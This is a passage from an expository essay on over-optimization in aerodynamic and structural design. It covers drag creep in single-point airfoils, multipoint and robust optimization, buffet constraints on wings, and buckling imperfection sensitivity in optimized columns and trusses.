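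Engineers had seen this two decades earlier. In *Application of Numerical Optimization to the Design of Supercritical Airfoils without Drag-Creep*, Hicks and Vanderplaats (1977) addressed the extra drag that airfoils designed for one flight condition can have below their design speed. Padula and Li recount in a NASA-supported study, *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, that minimizing drag at Mach 0.75 increased it near Mach 0.70. The 1977 pressure graphs also showed multiple shocks on the optimized airfoil away from its design speed. Padula and Li say that traditional methods tend to "over-optimize", while aircraft manufacturers prefer designs that leave room for changes, because they may later need to adapt an aircraft to new missions.

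*Aerodynamic Design Using Numerical Optimization* (Murman and Chapman, 1983) describes a redesign of the airfoil of the C-141 military transport. The engineers minimized drag at Mach 0.74 but also limited wave drag at Mach 0.72 to avoid drag creep.

### Why shock-free designs are fragile

Mathematical theorems also give reason to distrust an airfoil that has no shock at its design speed. *Morawetz's Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Transonic Flows* (Chen, 2023) describes the theorems, which Cathleen Morawetz proved in the 1950s. Suppose air flows smoothly past a symmetric airfoil, faster than sound in one region and slower elsewhere. Morawetz showed that after an arbitrary change to the surface inside the supersonic region, however small, no smooth flow exists at the same speed, so a shock must appear. Mathematicians later extended the result to changes in flight speed and to asymmetric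 airfoils.

The theorem applies to an idealized flow without friction, and it does not imply that the new shock must be strong. Chen notes later work indicating that small disturbances can produce only weak shocks. The theorem explains why an airfoil cannot remain perfectly shock-free as conditions vary, but the large penalty on Drela's airfoil came from the particular shape his program produced, with its flattened front and bump.

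Destarac, Carrier and colleagues (2018), in *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, found an even sharper change on seven optimized versions of the NACA 0012. Six teams had submitted them for a shared test problem, which was to minimize drag at Mach 0.85 in a frictionless flow while keeping the airfoil at least as thick as the original at every position. All seven shapes met this constraint, which rules out the kind of thinning that Drela's single thickness constraint had allowed.

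At the design speed, drag fell from 471 counts to between 28 and 86, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001. But Destarac and colleagues concluded that six of the seven shapes could each have two steady flows with different drag, so the result of a calculation could depend on whether the speed had been rising or falling. One team had found about 40 counts for its shape, while a first recalculation by another group gave about 90. On the shape with the lowest drag, the flow switched to its high-drag form when the Mach number fell from 0.85 to about 0.8494, a reduction in speed of less than 0.1 percent.

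The only shape whose drag changed smoothly had 85 counts at the design speed, about three times as much as the best. Destarac and colleagues suggest that very low drag at one point may come with instability nearby. But the shape with 86 counts also had a sudden jump, so very low drag cannot fully explain the jumps. The number of design variables cannot fully explain them either, because the airfoil whose drag changed smoothly had 799, though its optimizer smoothed the shape changes, while three of the others had fewer than 20. Seven shapes are also a small sample, and there was no comparison group of ordinary airfoils under the same conditions.

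### Single-point designs that held up

Optimizing an airfoil for one flight condition does not always make it worse at others. In *Airfoil Section Drag Reduction at Transonic Speeds by Numerical Optimization* (1975), Hicks, Vanderplaats and colleagues reshaped the upper surfaces of four existing airfoils, each for a single Mach number between 0.7 and 0.82. On one, the calculated shock drag fell to about a quarter of its original value. They checked three of the airfoils at other speeds and found no increase in drag at lower speeds. The rapid rise in drag at high speed also began at a higher Mach number, by about 0.04 on one airfoil and 0.02 on another.

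One likely reason is that the program had only four design variables, all in a smooth formula for the surface, so it could change the overall shape but not add a narrow bump. It also could not easily produce shock-free airfoils. Hicks and colleagues thought this might not matter much, because such airfoils often perform poorly away from their design condition. The 1977 study that found higher drag at lower speeds used new formulas that allowed a much wider range of shapes. That extra freedom may have made the higher drag possible, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

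Hicks and colleagues also started from airfoils with more room for improvement than Drela's DAE-11, which was already a second-generation design for its particular aircraft. Two of the three they checked were approximations of an older type, the NACA 6-series. Mason points out that designers of the related 6A series, working during and just after the Second World War, were not aiming for good performance near the speed of sound. One change to such an airfoil could therefore lower drag at several speeds at once.

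Sometimes an optimizer makes an omitted quantity worse without improving the objective. The 1974 study by Hicks and colleagues produced a nearly shock-free airfoil whose drag rose rapidly just above its design speed of Mach 0.8. They ran the optimization again, requiring drag to increase by less than 0.0015 between Mach 0.80 and 0.81. The new airfoil had a weak shock but exactly the same calculated drag at Mach 0.8. At least two shapes were therefore equally good by the program's measure, and the first run had happened to find the one with the steeper drag rise.

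Very small surface irregularities are a similar case. On the DAE-11 optimized for six lift coefficients, Drela found slight variations in curvature that made the calculated pressure uneven over most of the airfoil. They added almost no drag, so the optimizer neither removed them nor pushed them to an extreme. They can still matter to whoever builds the wing, and Drela notes that optimized shapes usually need smoothing afterward. The *ShapeBench* task limits the airfoil to at most twice the waviness of the NACA 0012.

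## Designing for several flight conditions and for uncertain ones

If an airfoil performs badly at speeds that the objective ignored, the obvious repair is to include those speeds. Multipoint optimization does this by minimizing a weighted sum of drag over several operating conditions:

F = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wᵣCᵣ

Here Cᵢ is the drag coefficient at condition i, wᵢ is the weight the designer gives that condition, and r is the number of conditions. The weights usually add up to 1. Each time the program changes the shape, it must calculate the flow at all r conditions, so adding conditions takes more computing.

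### One bump for each condition

Drela tried this on the DAE-11, starting with the two ends of its expected operating range. He weighted drag at a lift coefficient of 1.0 by one third and drag at 1.5 by two thirds. He found the unequal weights necessary to keep the less important lower end from spoiling performance at the upper end.

The resulting airfoil had two bumps, one where the separation bubble formed at each lift coefficient. Drag was low at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5 but clearly higher in between, which gave the drag polar a scalloped edge. The bumps were less pronounced than the one on the single-point airfoil, but Drela still judged the new airfoil worse in practice than the DAE-11.

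Drela then used six lift coefficients from 0.8 to 1.6, extending slightly past both ends of the expected range, with weights that rose from 5/45 at the lowest to 10/45 at the highest. The airfoil now had six bumps and much smaller drag penalties between the sampled values. Some penalty remained because, halfway between two sampled values, the separated air reattaches over the valley between two bumps, where it mixes more and adds drag. Drela called this a rather silly solution that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen.

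The transonic airfoil, the RAE 2822, went the same way but ended better. With one third of the weight on drag at Mach 0.68 and two thirds at Mach 0.74, the program produced two bumps, each where the shock wave meets the surface at one of those speeds. Above Mach 0.74 there was no improvement. Drela then used four speeds:

| Mach number | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |

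He considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, mainly because the steep rise in drag now began at a higher speed. The upper surface looked smooth, but a plot of the pressure waves in the supersonic air revealed four slight bumps, one for each sampled speed. They were much milder than the bumps on the DAE-11.

### How many conditions are enough

Drela proposed that, to get a smooth shape, designers need to increase the number of sampled flight conditions in proportion to the number of design variables. Each added variable allows a narrower bump, so the conditions have to be closer together for the bumps to merge into a smooth surface.

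Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range* that a designer with m free design variables needs at least m + 1 flight conditions to avoid fitting the shape too closely to the sampled ones.

The proof uses gradients. The gradient of drag at one condition lists the effect of a small change in each of the m variables. At the best design, the weighted sum of the r gradients is zero, since otherwise some small change would still lower the objective. The gradients therefore span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, some direction of change is at right angles to all of them. A small step of size t in that direction changes drag at the sampled conditions only by an amount proportional to t². At another Mach number, where the gradient is not at right angles to the step, the same step can reduce drag by an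 amount proportional to t, which is far larger when t is small.

Suppose, for example, that a bump of height b gives a drag of 10 + b² at the sampled speed and 12 + (1 − b)² at another speed. An optimizer given only the sampled speed chooses b = 0, with drag of 10 and 13. Raising b to 0.1 would increase drag by 0.01 at the sampled speed and reduce it by 0.19 at the other. If both speeds count equally, the optimizer chooses b = 0.5, where a small change in b lowers drag at one speed by about as much as it raises drag at the other.

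This resembles the linear problems described earlier, where the optimizer gave up all of an omitted quantity for a tiny gain in the objective. Changing the weights does not help, because the argument holds for any positive weights. However, the theorem concerns missed improvements. It does not prove that m + 1 conditions are enough, or that an airfoil designed with fewer will be worse than the one it replaces.

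The alternative is to reduce the degrees of freedom by using fewer variables or adding constraints, for example on how sharply the surface may curve. Drela recommended keeping the effective number to an absolute minimum, because the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of conditions. But he pointed out that nobody knows the right number in advance, and that too few variables may rule out a much better design.

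### Treating speed as uncertain

Multipoint optimization treats the operating conditions as a short list. Robust design treats them as a range, often with a probability for each value in it. If M is the Mach number and p(M) its probability density, a designer can minimize the expected drag,

E[C] = ∫ C(x, M) p(M) dM

where x stands for the shape and the integral runs over the whole range of speeds. Another option is to minimize the variance of drag, so that performance changes little with speed. Variance alone is a risky objective, since an airfoil with equally high drag at every speed would have none. Li and colleagues note that such methods work best when the designer can adjust average performance separately at little cost. A designer can also minimize the worst drag in the range, or look for changes that reduce drag at every speed together.

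Expected drag is an integral over speed, but a computer cannot calculate the flow at infinitely many speeds, so it has to replace the integral with a sum over a few of them. If those speeds stay fixed, the sum is just the multipoint objective again. The probabilities justify particular weights but do not prevent bumps, because the optimizer can lower the sum without lowering the integral by reducing drag at exactly the speeds in the sum. Minimizing the worst drag at a fixed list of speeds has the same weakness. Li and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it is equivalent to minimizing a suitably weighted sum.

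Huyse and Lewis had suggested a simple remedy, randomly shifting the sampled speeds at every step of the optimization. A bump that helps at one speed then doesn't stay useful for long, because that speed soon drops out of the sum.

Li and colleagues developed another remedy, the profile optimization method, which keeps the speeds fixed but changes the weights. Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate drag at every sampled speed, and divide by the current values so that each starts at 1.
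2. Use the gradients to predict how small changes in shape would affect drag at each speed.
3. Find a change that should reduce drag by the same target percentage at every sampled speed. If several would do, choose the one closest to the current shape.
4. Repeat until no such change exists, or until a step fails to help and the overall gain has become insignificant.

The method therefore never deliberately raises drag at one sampled speed to lower it at another. Keeping each change small also avoids arbitrary surface distortions, such as the slight irregularities on Drela's airfoils.

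Li and colleagues tested the method on the NACA 0012 with 20 free variables, a lift coefficient of 0.4 and speeds from Mach 0.7 to 0.8. They compared it with ordinary multipoint optimization and with the version that shifts the sampled speeds. Then they calculated drag at 24 evenly spaced speeds, most of which the optimizers had not used.

| Method, with four sampled speeds | Smallest reduction in drag | Largest reduction | Average reduction |
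|---|---|---|---|
| Profile optimization | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Multipoint, fixed speeds | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Expected drag, shifting speeds | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |

The profile method produced a smooth airfoil with no drag increase anywhere in the range, and sampling three, four or eight speeds gave nearly the same shape. But ordinary multipoint optimization reduced drag more, even at the speed where it helped least. It did so with four conditions, although the theorem calls for at least 21. Its drag curve had troughs at the four sampled speeds, but the peaks between them were still below the profile method's curve. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both rival methods gave consistently lower drag. They attribute this to the profile method's reliance on local gradients, which did not lead it to the better shapes.

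The troughs therefore indicate overfitting to the sampled speeds, but they don't show that the airfoil is bad. Shifting the speeds removed the troughs and gave slightly lower average drag, so it was the best of the three methods in this test. The comparison is limited because the calculation ignored friction, and therefore the separation bubbles that caused the worst bumps on the DAE-11. The NACA 0012 is also easy to improve at these speeds, where it has a strong shock. At a lift coefficient of 0.2, where the original airfoil was already close to optimal at the lower speeds, even the profile method gave slightly more drag near Mach 0.73 in exchange for much less at higher speeds.

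The drag curve had no troughs after 25 steps of the multipoint run. They developed only in the last few steps. Stopping early would have avoided them, but a designer would need to check the drag at unsampled speeds to know when to stop.

### Letting the optimizer choose the speed

Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, changed the objective instead of adding flight conditions. Airlines care about how far an aircraft can fly on its fuel, which for a jet depends on the range factor, M × L/D. Poole and colleagues maximized this factor and let the optimizer choose the speed as well as the shape. They held M² times the lift coefficient constant, so the wing always supported the same weight.

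They also had to add a term for induced drag, the drag a wing of finite length creates by producing lift. Without this term, the best airfoils were again free of shocks, and so likely to be fragile. A large induced-drag term favored flying faster, because a faster wing needs a lower lift coefficient and has less induced drag. The best design then flew fast enough to have a weak shock. NASA engineers designing airfoils for this speed range had already found that allowing a weak shock reduced the penalties at other speeds.

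For comparison, Poole and colleagues minimized drag at Mach 0.75 alone, and then at Mach 0.73 and 0.75 with equal weights. At Mach 0.75, the two-point airfoil had only slightly more drag than the single-point one, with a drag coefficient of 0.0012 against 0.0011. Both performed poorly across a wide band of speeds, while the airfoils optimized for range had lower drag than the original NACA 0012 at every speed tested. Optimizing each airfoil for range took only one flow calculation per trial shape.

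However, this comparison favors the range-optimized airfoils. The drag-minimized ones were designed for loads, measured as M² times the lift coefficient, of about 0.30 to 0.32, but the tests used loads from 0.35 to 0.50. Each range-optimized airfoil was tested at exactly the load it was designed for. The induced-drag term also corresponded to a short wing, with a span only about three times its average chord. With a value suited to a very long wing, the optimizer usually returned to shock-free designs. The results show that a more complete objective can discourage fragile designs without a longer list of conditions, but how well it does so depends on getting its terms right.

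### A wing with 720 shape variables

A whole wing, unlike an airfoil, can twist and change thickness along its span. Engineers compare wing design methods using the Common Research Model, a NASA aircraft shape similar in size to a Boeing 777.

In *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, Lyu, Kenway and Martins optimized the wing without the fuselage or tail. The program could move 720 control points to minimize drag at Mach 0.85 and a lift coefficient of 0.5. It had to keep the wing's internal volume and limit the pitching moment, but it could reduce thickness to a quarter of the original at any point.

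Drag fell from 199.7 counts to 182.8, or 8.5 percent, and the shock disappeared. Part of this gain reflects the starting wing, which NASA's designers had shaped to work with a fuselage and had deliberately given some features to make it more interesting for research. The program also made the outer wing very thin and moved the volume toward the root, where the wing is wider. This gave the outer wing a sharp leading edge, where the flow tends to separate when the wing's angle changes. Lyu and colleagues attribute the sharp edge to the loose thickness limit combined with the single flight condition.

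They then minimized average drag over five conditions: the original one, two at the same speed with lift 10 percent higher and 10 percent lower, and two with the same lift at Mach 0.84 and 0.86.

| Measure | Original wing | Single-point | Five-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drag at the main condition | 199.7 counts | 182.8 counts | about 2 counts above single-point |
| Shock at the main condition | strong | none | weak |
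| Highest range factor at any condition | 13.90 | 14.46 | 14.47 |

The drag figures for the original and single-point wings come from a fine computing grid, and the two-count difference comes from a coarser one. The range factors include an allowance of 100 counts for the drag of the fuselage, tail and engines.

The five-point wing's drag reduction was roughly an eighth smaller than the single-point wing's, but the five-point wing stayed within 1 percent of its best range factor over a larger set of speeds and lift coefficients. Its best range factor was also slightly higher than the single-point wing's, which is possible because neither wing reached its best exactly at the main condition. Lyu and colleagues show the improvement at other conditions as contour maps and do not list drag for each one, so the size of that improvement is less clear than the size of the lost drag reduction.

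The wing improved over a broad range of conditions even though five design conditions are far fewer than the theorem requires for 720 variables. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' airfoil test, where four conditions were too few for the theorem but enough to reduce drag at every speed. It also fits Drela's finding that an optimizer uses much milder bumps to manage shocks than to manage separation bubbles.

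The wing also provides some evidence for using fewer variables. With 192 variables instead of 720, the single-point optimum had only 0.6 counts more drag at the main condition and took 40 percent fewer steps to find. With 18, it had 5.4 counts more. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the wings designed with fewer variables also performed better at other conditions, as Drela's argument would predict.

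### Buffet

When a wing flies too fast or at too high a lift coefficient, the air separates behind the shock. The shock then moves back and forth, and the changing forces shake the aircraft. This shaking, called buffet, makes the aircraft harder to control and can damage it if severe. European rules require airliners to cruise with a lift margin of at least 30 percent before buffet starts, enough for a turn at a 40-degree bank.

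Kenway and Martins, in *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, studied how this requirement interacts with optimization. They optimized the wing of the Common Research Model, with its fuselage and tail included, using 216 shape variables and nine twist variables. They required the wing to be at least as thick as the original at every point, which prevented the thin outer wing of the earlier study.

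Simulating the shaking itself would have taken too much computing, so they measured how much of the wing had separated flow. At each point on the surface, let θ be the angle between the local flow and the direction of the oncoming air, and let χ be 1 where the local flow runs backward (cos θ ≤ 0) and 0 elsewhere. The separation measure is

S = (1/A) ∫ χ dA

where A is the reference area of the wing and the integral runs over its surface. In practice they replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that the optimizer could calculate gradients. They required S to be at most 4 percent at two demanding conditions, one with 30 percent more lift than normal cruise and one at Mach 0.89. They chose 4 percent because it agreed best with an established way of predicting buffet. It also matched wind-tunnel measurements on the original aircraft at two speeds, though they note that more comparisons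 are needed.

Kenway and Martins ran seven optimizations with different combinations of conditions and constraints. To compare the results, they averaged the range factor over each aircraft's usable cruising conditions, which run from Mach 0.83 to 0.86 and from the highest altitude the buffet margin allows to 4,000 feet below it.

| Conditions in the objective | Limit on separated flow | Average range factor compared with the original |
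|---|---|---|
| Cruise only | no | −4.6% |
| Cruise and two near buffet, equal weights | no | −0.5% |
| The same three, with two thirds of the weight on cruise | no | +1.1% |
| Cruise only | yes | about the same |
| Five near cruise | no | +0.6% |
| Five near cruise | yes | +2.0% |
| Five near cruise, with the optimizer choosing the lift | yes | +2.1% |

The single-point design had 3.4 percent less drag at its chosen condition and the highest peak range factor of the seven designs. But the peak lay beyond the buffet margin, so an airliner could not use it. The region where the range factor was within 1 percent of its peak was also only about a ninth as large as on the original aircraft.

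Optimizing for five conditions removed most of this narrowness but not the buffet problem. All five were close to normal cruise, where little air separates, so drag there gave almost no indication of what would happen with 30 percent more lift. The optimizer could therefore lower the lift at which buffet began without making the objective worse. The usable conditions then moved to lower lift coefficients, where the aircraft was less efficient. Adding the limit on separated flow raised the average gain from 0.6 to 2.0 percent.

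A designer can also delay buffet without a constraint, by adding drag near the buffet limit to the objective. The design with three equal weights used this approach and had the best buffet limit of the seven, but its drag at normal cruise was 2.8 counts higher than the original's, and it had two shocks there. Drag near the limit is only a proxy for separated flow, and the optimizer kept reducing that drag long after the aircraft had enough margin. A constraint stops influencing the design once the design meets it. Kenway and Martins recommend constraints for this reason, and also because a design optimized for a weighted sum might not meet the requirement.

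### Choosing the conditions and paying for them

Giving cruise more weight, with no other change to the problem, turned the three-condition design's slight loss into a 1.1 percent gain. Kenway and Martins describe the better weights as arbitrary and do not expect them to work for every aircraft. Drela also found that good weights are hard to estimate without experience of similar problems, and that the best conditions to sample are not obvious beforehand. Based on limited experience, he favored sampling slightly beyond the expected range, as he had done with six lift coefficients.

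Designers have tried several ways to make these choices less arbitrary. Some calculate weights from how airlines use their aircraft, to minimize the fuel burned by a whole fleet. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* (Buckley, Zhou and Zingg, 2010) used 18 operating conditions for one airfoil. According to Kenway and Martins, this study dealt with buffet only implicitly, by adding drag at off-design conditions to the objective. An optimization over many conditions can therefore still use drag as a proxy for another quality.

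Computing time limits how many flight conditions an optimization can include. The single-point optimization of the full aircraft took 900 processor-hours. The five-condition version took about 2,900, and the one that also limited separated flow at two more conditions took about 5,600. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of conditions, satisfying the theorem for this wing's 225 variables would take about 200,000 processor-hours. The actual time would be lower, because every thickness limit that the wing reaches removes a degree of freedom.

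Several methods reduce the time these optimizations take. Lyu and colleagues ran 638 of their 745 optimization steps on a coarse grid and only 18 on the finest, and estimated that using the finest grid throughout would have required 23 times as much computation. Li and colleagues calculated the flow at different speeds on separate processors, so adding speeds required more processors but no more time.

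In *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions*, Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025) compared seven search methods on two airfoils and a wing. Four used gradients, which require a specialized solver that is difficult to build and sometimes fails to converge. The other three used only the calculated drag and constraints. One of these, Bayesian optimization, builds a fast statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next shape to try. In a frictionless test of the NACA 0012 airfoil, Bayesian optimization needed about as many flow calculations as the gradient methods, if a gradient counts as one calculation.

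This could let engineers use multipoint design on problems where they have no reliable gradients. But Plaban and colleagues used one flight condition per shape and fewer than 50 variables, so their results are only indirect evidence about how much computation many conditions would require. A more efficient search reduces the number of shapes to try, but each shape still needs a flow calculation for every condition.

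### Requirements that nobody listed

Adding flight conditions protects the listed qualities at more speeds and loads, but it does not protect a quality the designer left out. Drela's six-point airfoil had a strongly curved trailing edge, a hollow in its upper surface and a wavy underside, all of which would be difficult to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. Sampling 60 lift coefficients instead of six might have removed the bumps, but drag does not measure ease of construction, however many lift coefficients are sampled. Drela expected to need a new set of constraints and another run. He concluded that optimization is still trial and error, except that the designer now adjusts the problem statement instead of the shape.

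The same holds for structural weight. The single-point wing by Lyu and colleagues was so thin toward the tip, where its thickness was only 3.3 percent of its chord, that it would need a much heavier structure. When they required every part of the wing to be at least as thick as the original, drag rose by five counts. They thought the lighter structure would probably make up for this, but confirming it would require a calculation that includes both drag and weight.

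A designer who adds several conditions can still leave others out. Optimizing for five cruise conditions gave that wing a less sharp leading edge, but Lyu and colleagues thought the optimization would also need a low-speed condition. On the full aircraft, all seven optimized designs were worse than the original in a region between Mach 0.86 and 0.88 at low lift, although some were only slightly worse.

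Kenway and Martins found that region by calculating the flow over each finished aircraft at 400 to 500 combinations of speed and lift. This check takes less computing time than including all those conditions in the optimization, because the program runs it only once. For the five-condition design with the limit on separated flow, it took about 1,400 processor-hours, a quarter of the time spent on optimization. But the check can find problems only in the quantities that the program calculates. A map of drag alone would have shown the single-point aircraft's excellent peak, but not that buffet kept the aircraft from reaching it.

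## Structures optimized for one load or for a perfect shape

A wing flying outside its design conditions usually just has more drag, but a column or dome can collapse. Engineers who optimize structures often leave out either an operating condition, in the form of a load the structure might face, or a physical effect, in the form of the small difference between the calculated shape and the built one.

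### Buckling and small flaws

A slender column under a growing load stays straight at first and then bows sideways, or buckles. For a perfectly straight column with hinged ends, this begins at the load

P = π²EI/L²

where L is the column's length, E is the stiffness of its material, and I measures how far the material in its cross-section lies from the axis of bending. The strength of the material does not appear, so a slender column can buckle long before the load would crush it.

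Hutchinson and Koiter, in *Postbuckling Theory*, describe what happens next with a formula for the load a perfect structure carries once it has started to buckle:

P = P₀(1 + aδ + bδ² + …)

Here P₀ is the buckling load of the perfect structure, δ is the size of the sideways deflection, and a and b are constants that depend on the structure. For a simple column or a flat plate, a is zero and b is positive, so further bending takes more load. Small flaws then barely change the load at which serious bending starts.

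If a is zero and b is negative, the structure can carry less as soon as it buckles. A real structure of this kind never reaches P₀, because its flaws make it bend from the start and it gives way at some lower load Pₘ. In his doctoral thesis of 1945, W. T. Koiter showed that for small flaws

1 − Pₘ/P₀ ≈ Sε^(2/3)

where ε is the size of the flaw and S is the structure's imperfection sensitivity. A flaw of 0.001 gives ε^(2/3) = 0.01, ten times the flaw itself. Making the flaw eight times smaller reduces the loss only by a factor of four, so careful workmanship helps less than one might expect. If a is not zero, the power is one half for flaws in the harmful direction, which is worse still.

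The theory has good experimental support. When Roorda loaded a simple two-bar frame slightly off center, his measurements agreed closely with the predictions. Thin shells are the best-known case of high sensitivity. According to Hutchinson and Koiter, shells tested in the early 1900s frequently buckled at as little as a quarter of the calculated load. This sensitivity comes from the shells' geometry rather than from optimization. A plain cylinder under compression has many buckling shapes with almost the same buckling load.

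### Why optimization brings buckling loads together

An optimizer can introduce the same kind of coincidence into a structure that lacked it. The engineer J. M. T. Thompson argued this in *Optimization as a generator of structural instability* (1972), and again with G. W. Hunt in *Dangers of structural optimization* (1974). Among other structures, they studied the lattice column, in which light diagonal braces connect a few long members, as in a crane boom.

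A lattice column can buckle as a whole, or one of its long members can buckle between two braces. Suppose the braces run at 45 degrees. If the designer makes the column wider, it needs fewer braces but each one is longer, so the total amount of material stays the same. The load at which the whole column buckles rises with the square of the width. But the unbraced pieces of each member get longer too, and the load at which they buckle falls with the square of the width. In units chosen so that both loads are 100 at a width of 1, and ignoring any flexibility in the braces, this gives:

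| Width | Whole column buckles at | One member buckles at | Calculated failure load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 156 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 123 | 81 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 121 | 83 | 83 |
| 1.2 | 144 | 69 | 69 |

The column fails at the lower of the two buckling loads, so its failure load is highest at the width where they are equal. At any other width, it has spare resistance to one kind of buckling, which the optimizer can trade for more resistance to the other. Minimizing weight for a required load also makes the two loads equal, because the optimizer can remove the material that provides the spare resistance.

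With more design variables, an optimizer that has made the two lowest buckling loads equal may be able to raise both together until they equal the third. Triantafyllidis and Peek note in *On Stability and the Worst Imperfection Shape in Solids* that more design parameters lead to more simultaneous buckling modes, where a mode is one shape in which a structure can buckle. Drela's airfoils also became more fragile as he added degrees of freedom.

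Buckling loads can also coincide when the design isn't being optimized for buckling. Ferrari and Sigmund (2025), in *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, point out that designing for maximum stiffness or minimum stress often produces slender members loaded along their length, which tend to reach their buckling loads at the same time. Current methods still have to deal with coincident modes, which are hard to identify because any mixture of two of them is also a possible buckling shape. *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026) proposes a way to find the number and shapes of the modes that coincide at the optimum in a column and in reinforced plates.

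### How two kinds of buckling interact

The column with equal buckling loads is the strongest in the table. But the calculation treats the two kinds of buckling as independent, and in a real column each can trigger the other.

A slide titled *buckling of perfect and imperfect configurations that exhibit modal interaction* describes how an imperfect plate with stiffening ribs buckles. The plate starts to bend as soon as it carries any load. Bending increases the compression on one side, and the thin skin between the ribs on that side buckles early. Buckled skin resists further compression less well, so the plate becomes more flexible and bends more, which buckles more skin. Plates are most sensitive to imperfections near the design in which the skin and the whole plate would buckle at the same load.

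Local and overall buckling can each be harmless alone. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) explains that a stiffened plate remains stable after buckling if its local and overall buckling loads are well separated. As these two loads approach each other, new paths appear along which the load drops steeply. For this reason, Hutchinson and Koiter criticized the "naive approach" of trying to equalize local and overall buckling stresses.

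Tests on optimized structures provide some physical evidence for this. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminum panels until they collapsed. They had designed the panels with a program based on standard linear theory, which finds buckling loads for a perfect shape. In all five, the final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes.

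Peek and Triantafyllidis, in *Worst Shapes of Imperfections for Space Trusses with Many Simultaneously Buckling Members*, cite Thompson and Hunt among those who found lattice columns very sensitive to imperfections when the column and its members buckle at about the same load. They also mention a lattice dome in Bucharest that failed at an estimated 40 percent of its theoretical buckling load. The dome is evidence that flaws can severely weaken a lattice structure, but the paper does not describe it as optimized.

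How much a flaw weakens a structure also depends on the kind of flaw. In trusses where many bars buckle together, Peek and Triantafyllidis found that curved bars and off-center connections reduce the failure load by an amount proportional to ε^(2/3), where ε is the size of the flaw. Misplaced joints and bars of slightly wrong length have an effect at most proportional to ε, which is much smaller for small flaws. This assumes that the truss as a whole is stable until its individual bars buckle.

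A structure that is more sensitive to flaws can still be stronger than the alternatives. If flaws took 25 percent off the failure load of the lattice column at a width of 1.0 but only 5 percent at a width of 0.9, the narrower column would be slightly stronger, at 77 against 75. If they took only 15 percent off the wider column, it would still be the stronger one. Something like the second case occurs in cylinders with lengthwise stiffeners. Hutchinson and Koiter report that attaching the stiffeners to the outside instead of the inside can double the calculated buckling load but also makes the cylinder much more sensitive to imperfections. Tests confirmed that the cylinder is still stronger with outside stiffeners.

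### A column that crushes and buckles at the same load

Kouhia and colleagues worked through an example simple enough to check by hand. A square column of width b and length L stands fixed at its base. They model it as a rigid bar on a spring that resists tilting, and the spring softens as the material yields. The designer chooses the width and the material's yield strength σ, while its stiffness E stays the same. A perfect column has these properties:

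- crushing load = σb²
- buckling load = Eb⁴/(4L²)
- cost = σb²L

The naive design makes the buckling load and the crushing load both equal to the load the column must carry. If the material never yielded, the column could carry slightly more load as it leaned after buckling, so buckling alone would not make it sensitive to flaws. But a column about to be crushed has little strength left to resist bending.

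Suppose a builder sets the column at a small initial tilt θ₀, measured in radians. In the version of the model that ignores the effect of compression on bending strength, the load P at which the column balances at a total tilt θ is approximately

P/P₀ = 1 − kθ² − θ₀/θ, with k = (r² − ½)/3 and r = (b/L)/(σ/E)

The term θ₀/θ comes from the initial tilt and kθ² from the yielding material. The load is highest when θ³ = θ₀/(2k), and putting this back into the formula gives

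Pₘ/P₀ = 1 − 3k^(1/3)(θ₀/2)^(2/3)

which is Koiter's two-thirds law again. For the naive design, r works out to 4L/b. Take a tilt of 0.001 radians, which puts the top of a two-meter column two millimeters out of line:

| Length divided by width | r | k | Loss of buckling load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2,133 | 24.3% |
| 10 | 40 | 533 | 15.3% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's general formula; the paper does not list them. Its simplified expression for the sensitivity does not follow from that formula. The general formula is an approximation that somewhat exaggerates the loss. Solving the equation it came from gives about 20 percent for the slender column and 14 percent for the stockier one. But Kouhia and colleagues show that including the effect of compression on bending strength considerably lowers the load the column can carry. Either way, a barely visible tilt would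 make a column designed to carry exactly its required load fail below that load.

Cost in this formula is the crushing load times the length, so every column that exactly meets the crushing requirement costs the same. A column with twice the cross-sectional area and half the yield strength would cost no more, and its buckling load would be four times as high. The naive design is the most slender of many equally cheap columns. As with Hicks and colleagues' two airfoils of equal drag, the fragile design scored no better on the objective than a safer one.

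Kouhia and colleagues then minimized cost and imperfection sensitivity together, requiring the column to carry its load even with an initial tilt of 0.005 radians. The best designs always used the weakest material allowed, and therefore the stockiest column. This result depends on their assumption that cost rises in proportion to strength. If a stronger material cost only slightly more, slender columns would be cheaper, and designers would have to trade cost against imperfection sensitivity.

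### Trusses designed for a single load

A truss is a framework of straight bars connected at joints. *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1997) examines trusses that an optimizer designed for one load. The optimizer divides a fixed volume of material among a set of possible bars, and it can remove a bar by giving it no material. It minimizes compliance, which is the load multiplied by the distance it moves the joints, so a low value means a stiff truss.

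This resembles the shared-budget problem because the bars share a fixed volume of material. The omitted quantity is resistance to loads that the designer did not list. Any bar that provides only this resistance leaves less material for the bars that resist the listed load.

Their first example has six joints, two of them fixed. The best truss for the given load uses five bars and has a compliance of 16.000. One bar can turn freely about one of its ends, so an arbitrarily small force at the other end, in any direction except along the bar, gives infinite compliance. The truss has no stiffness against that force, so here the omitted quantity reaches its limit.

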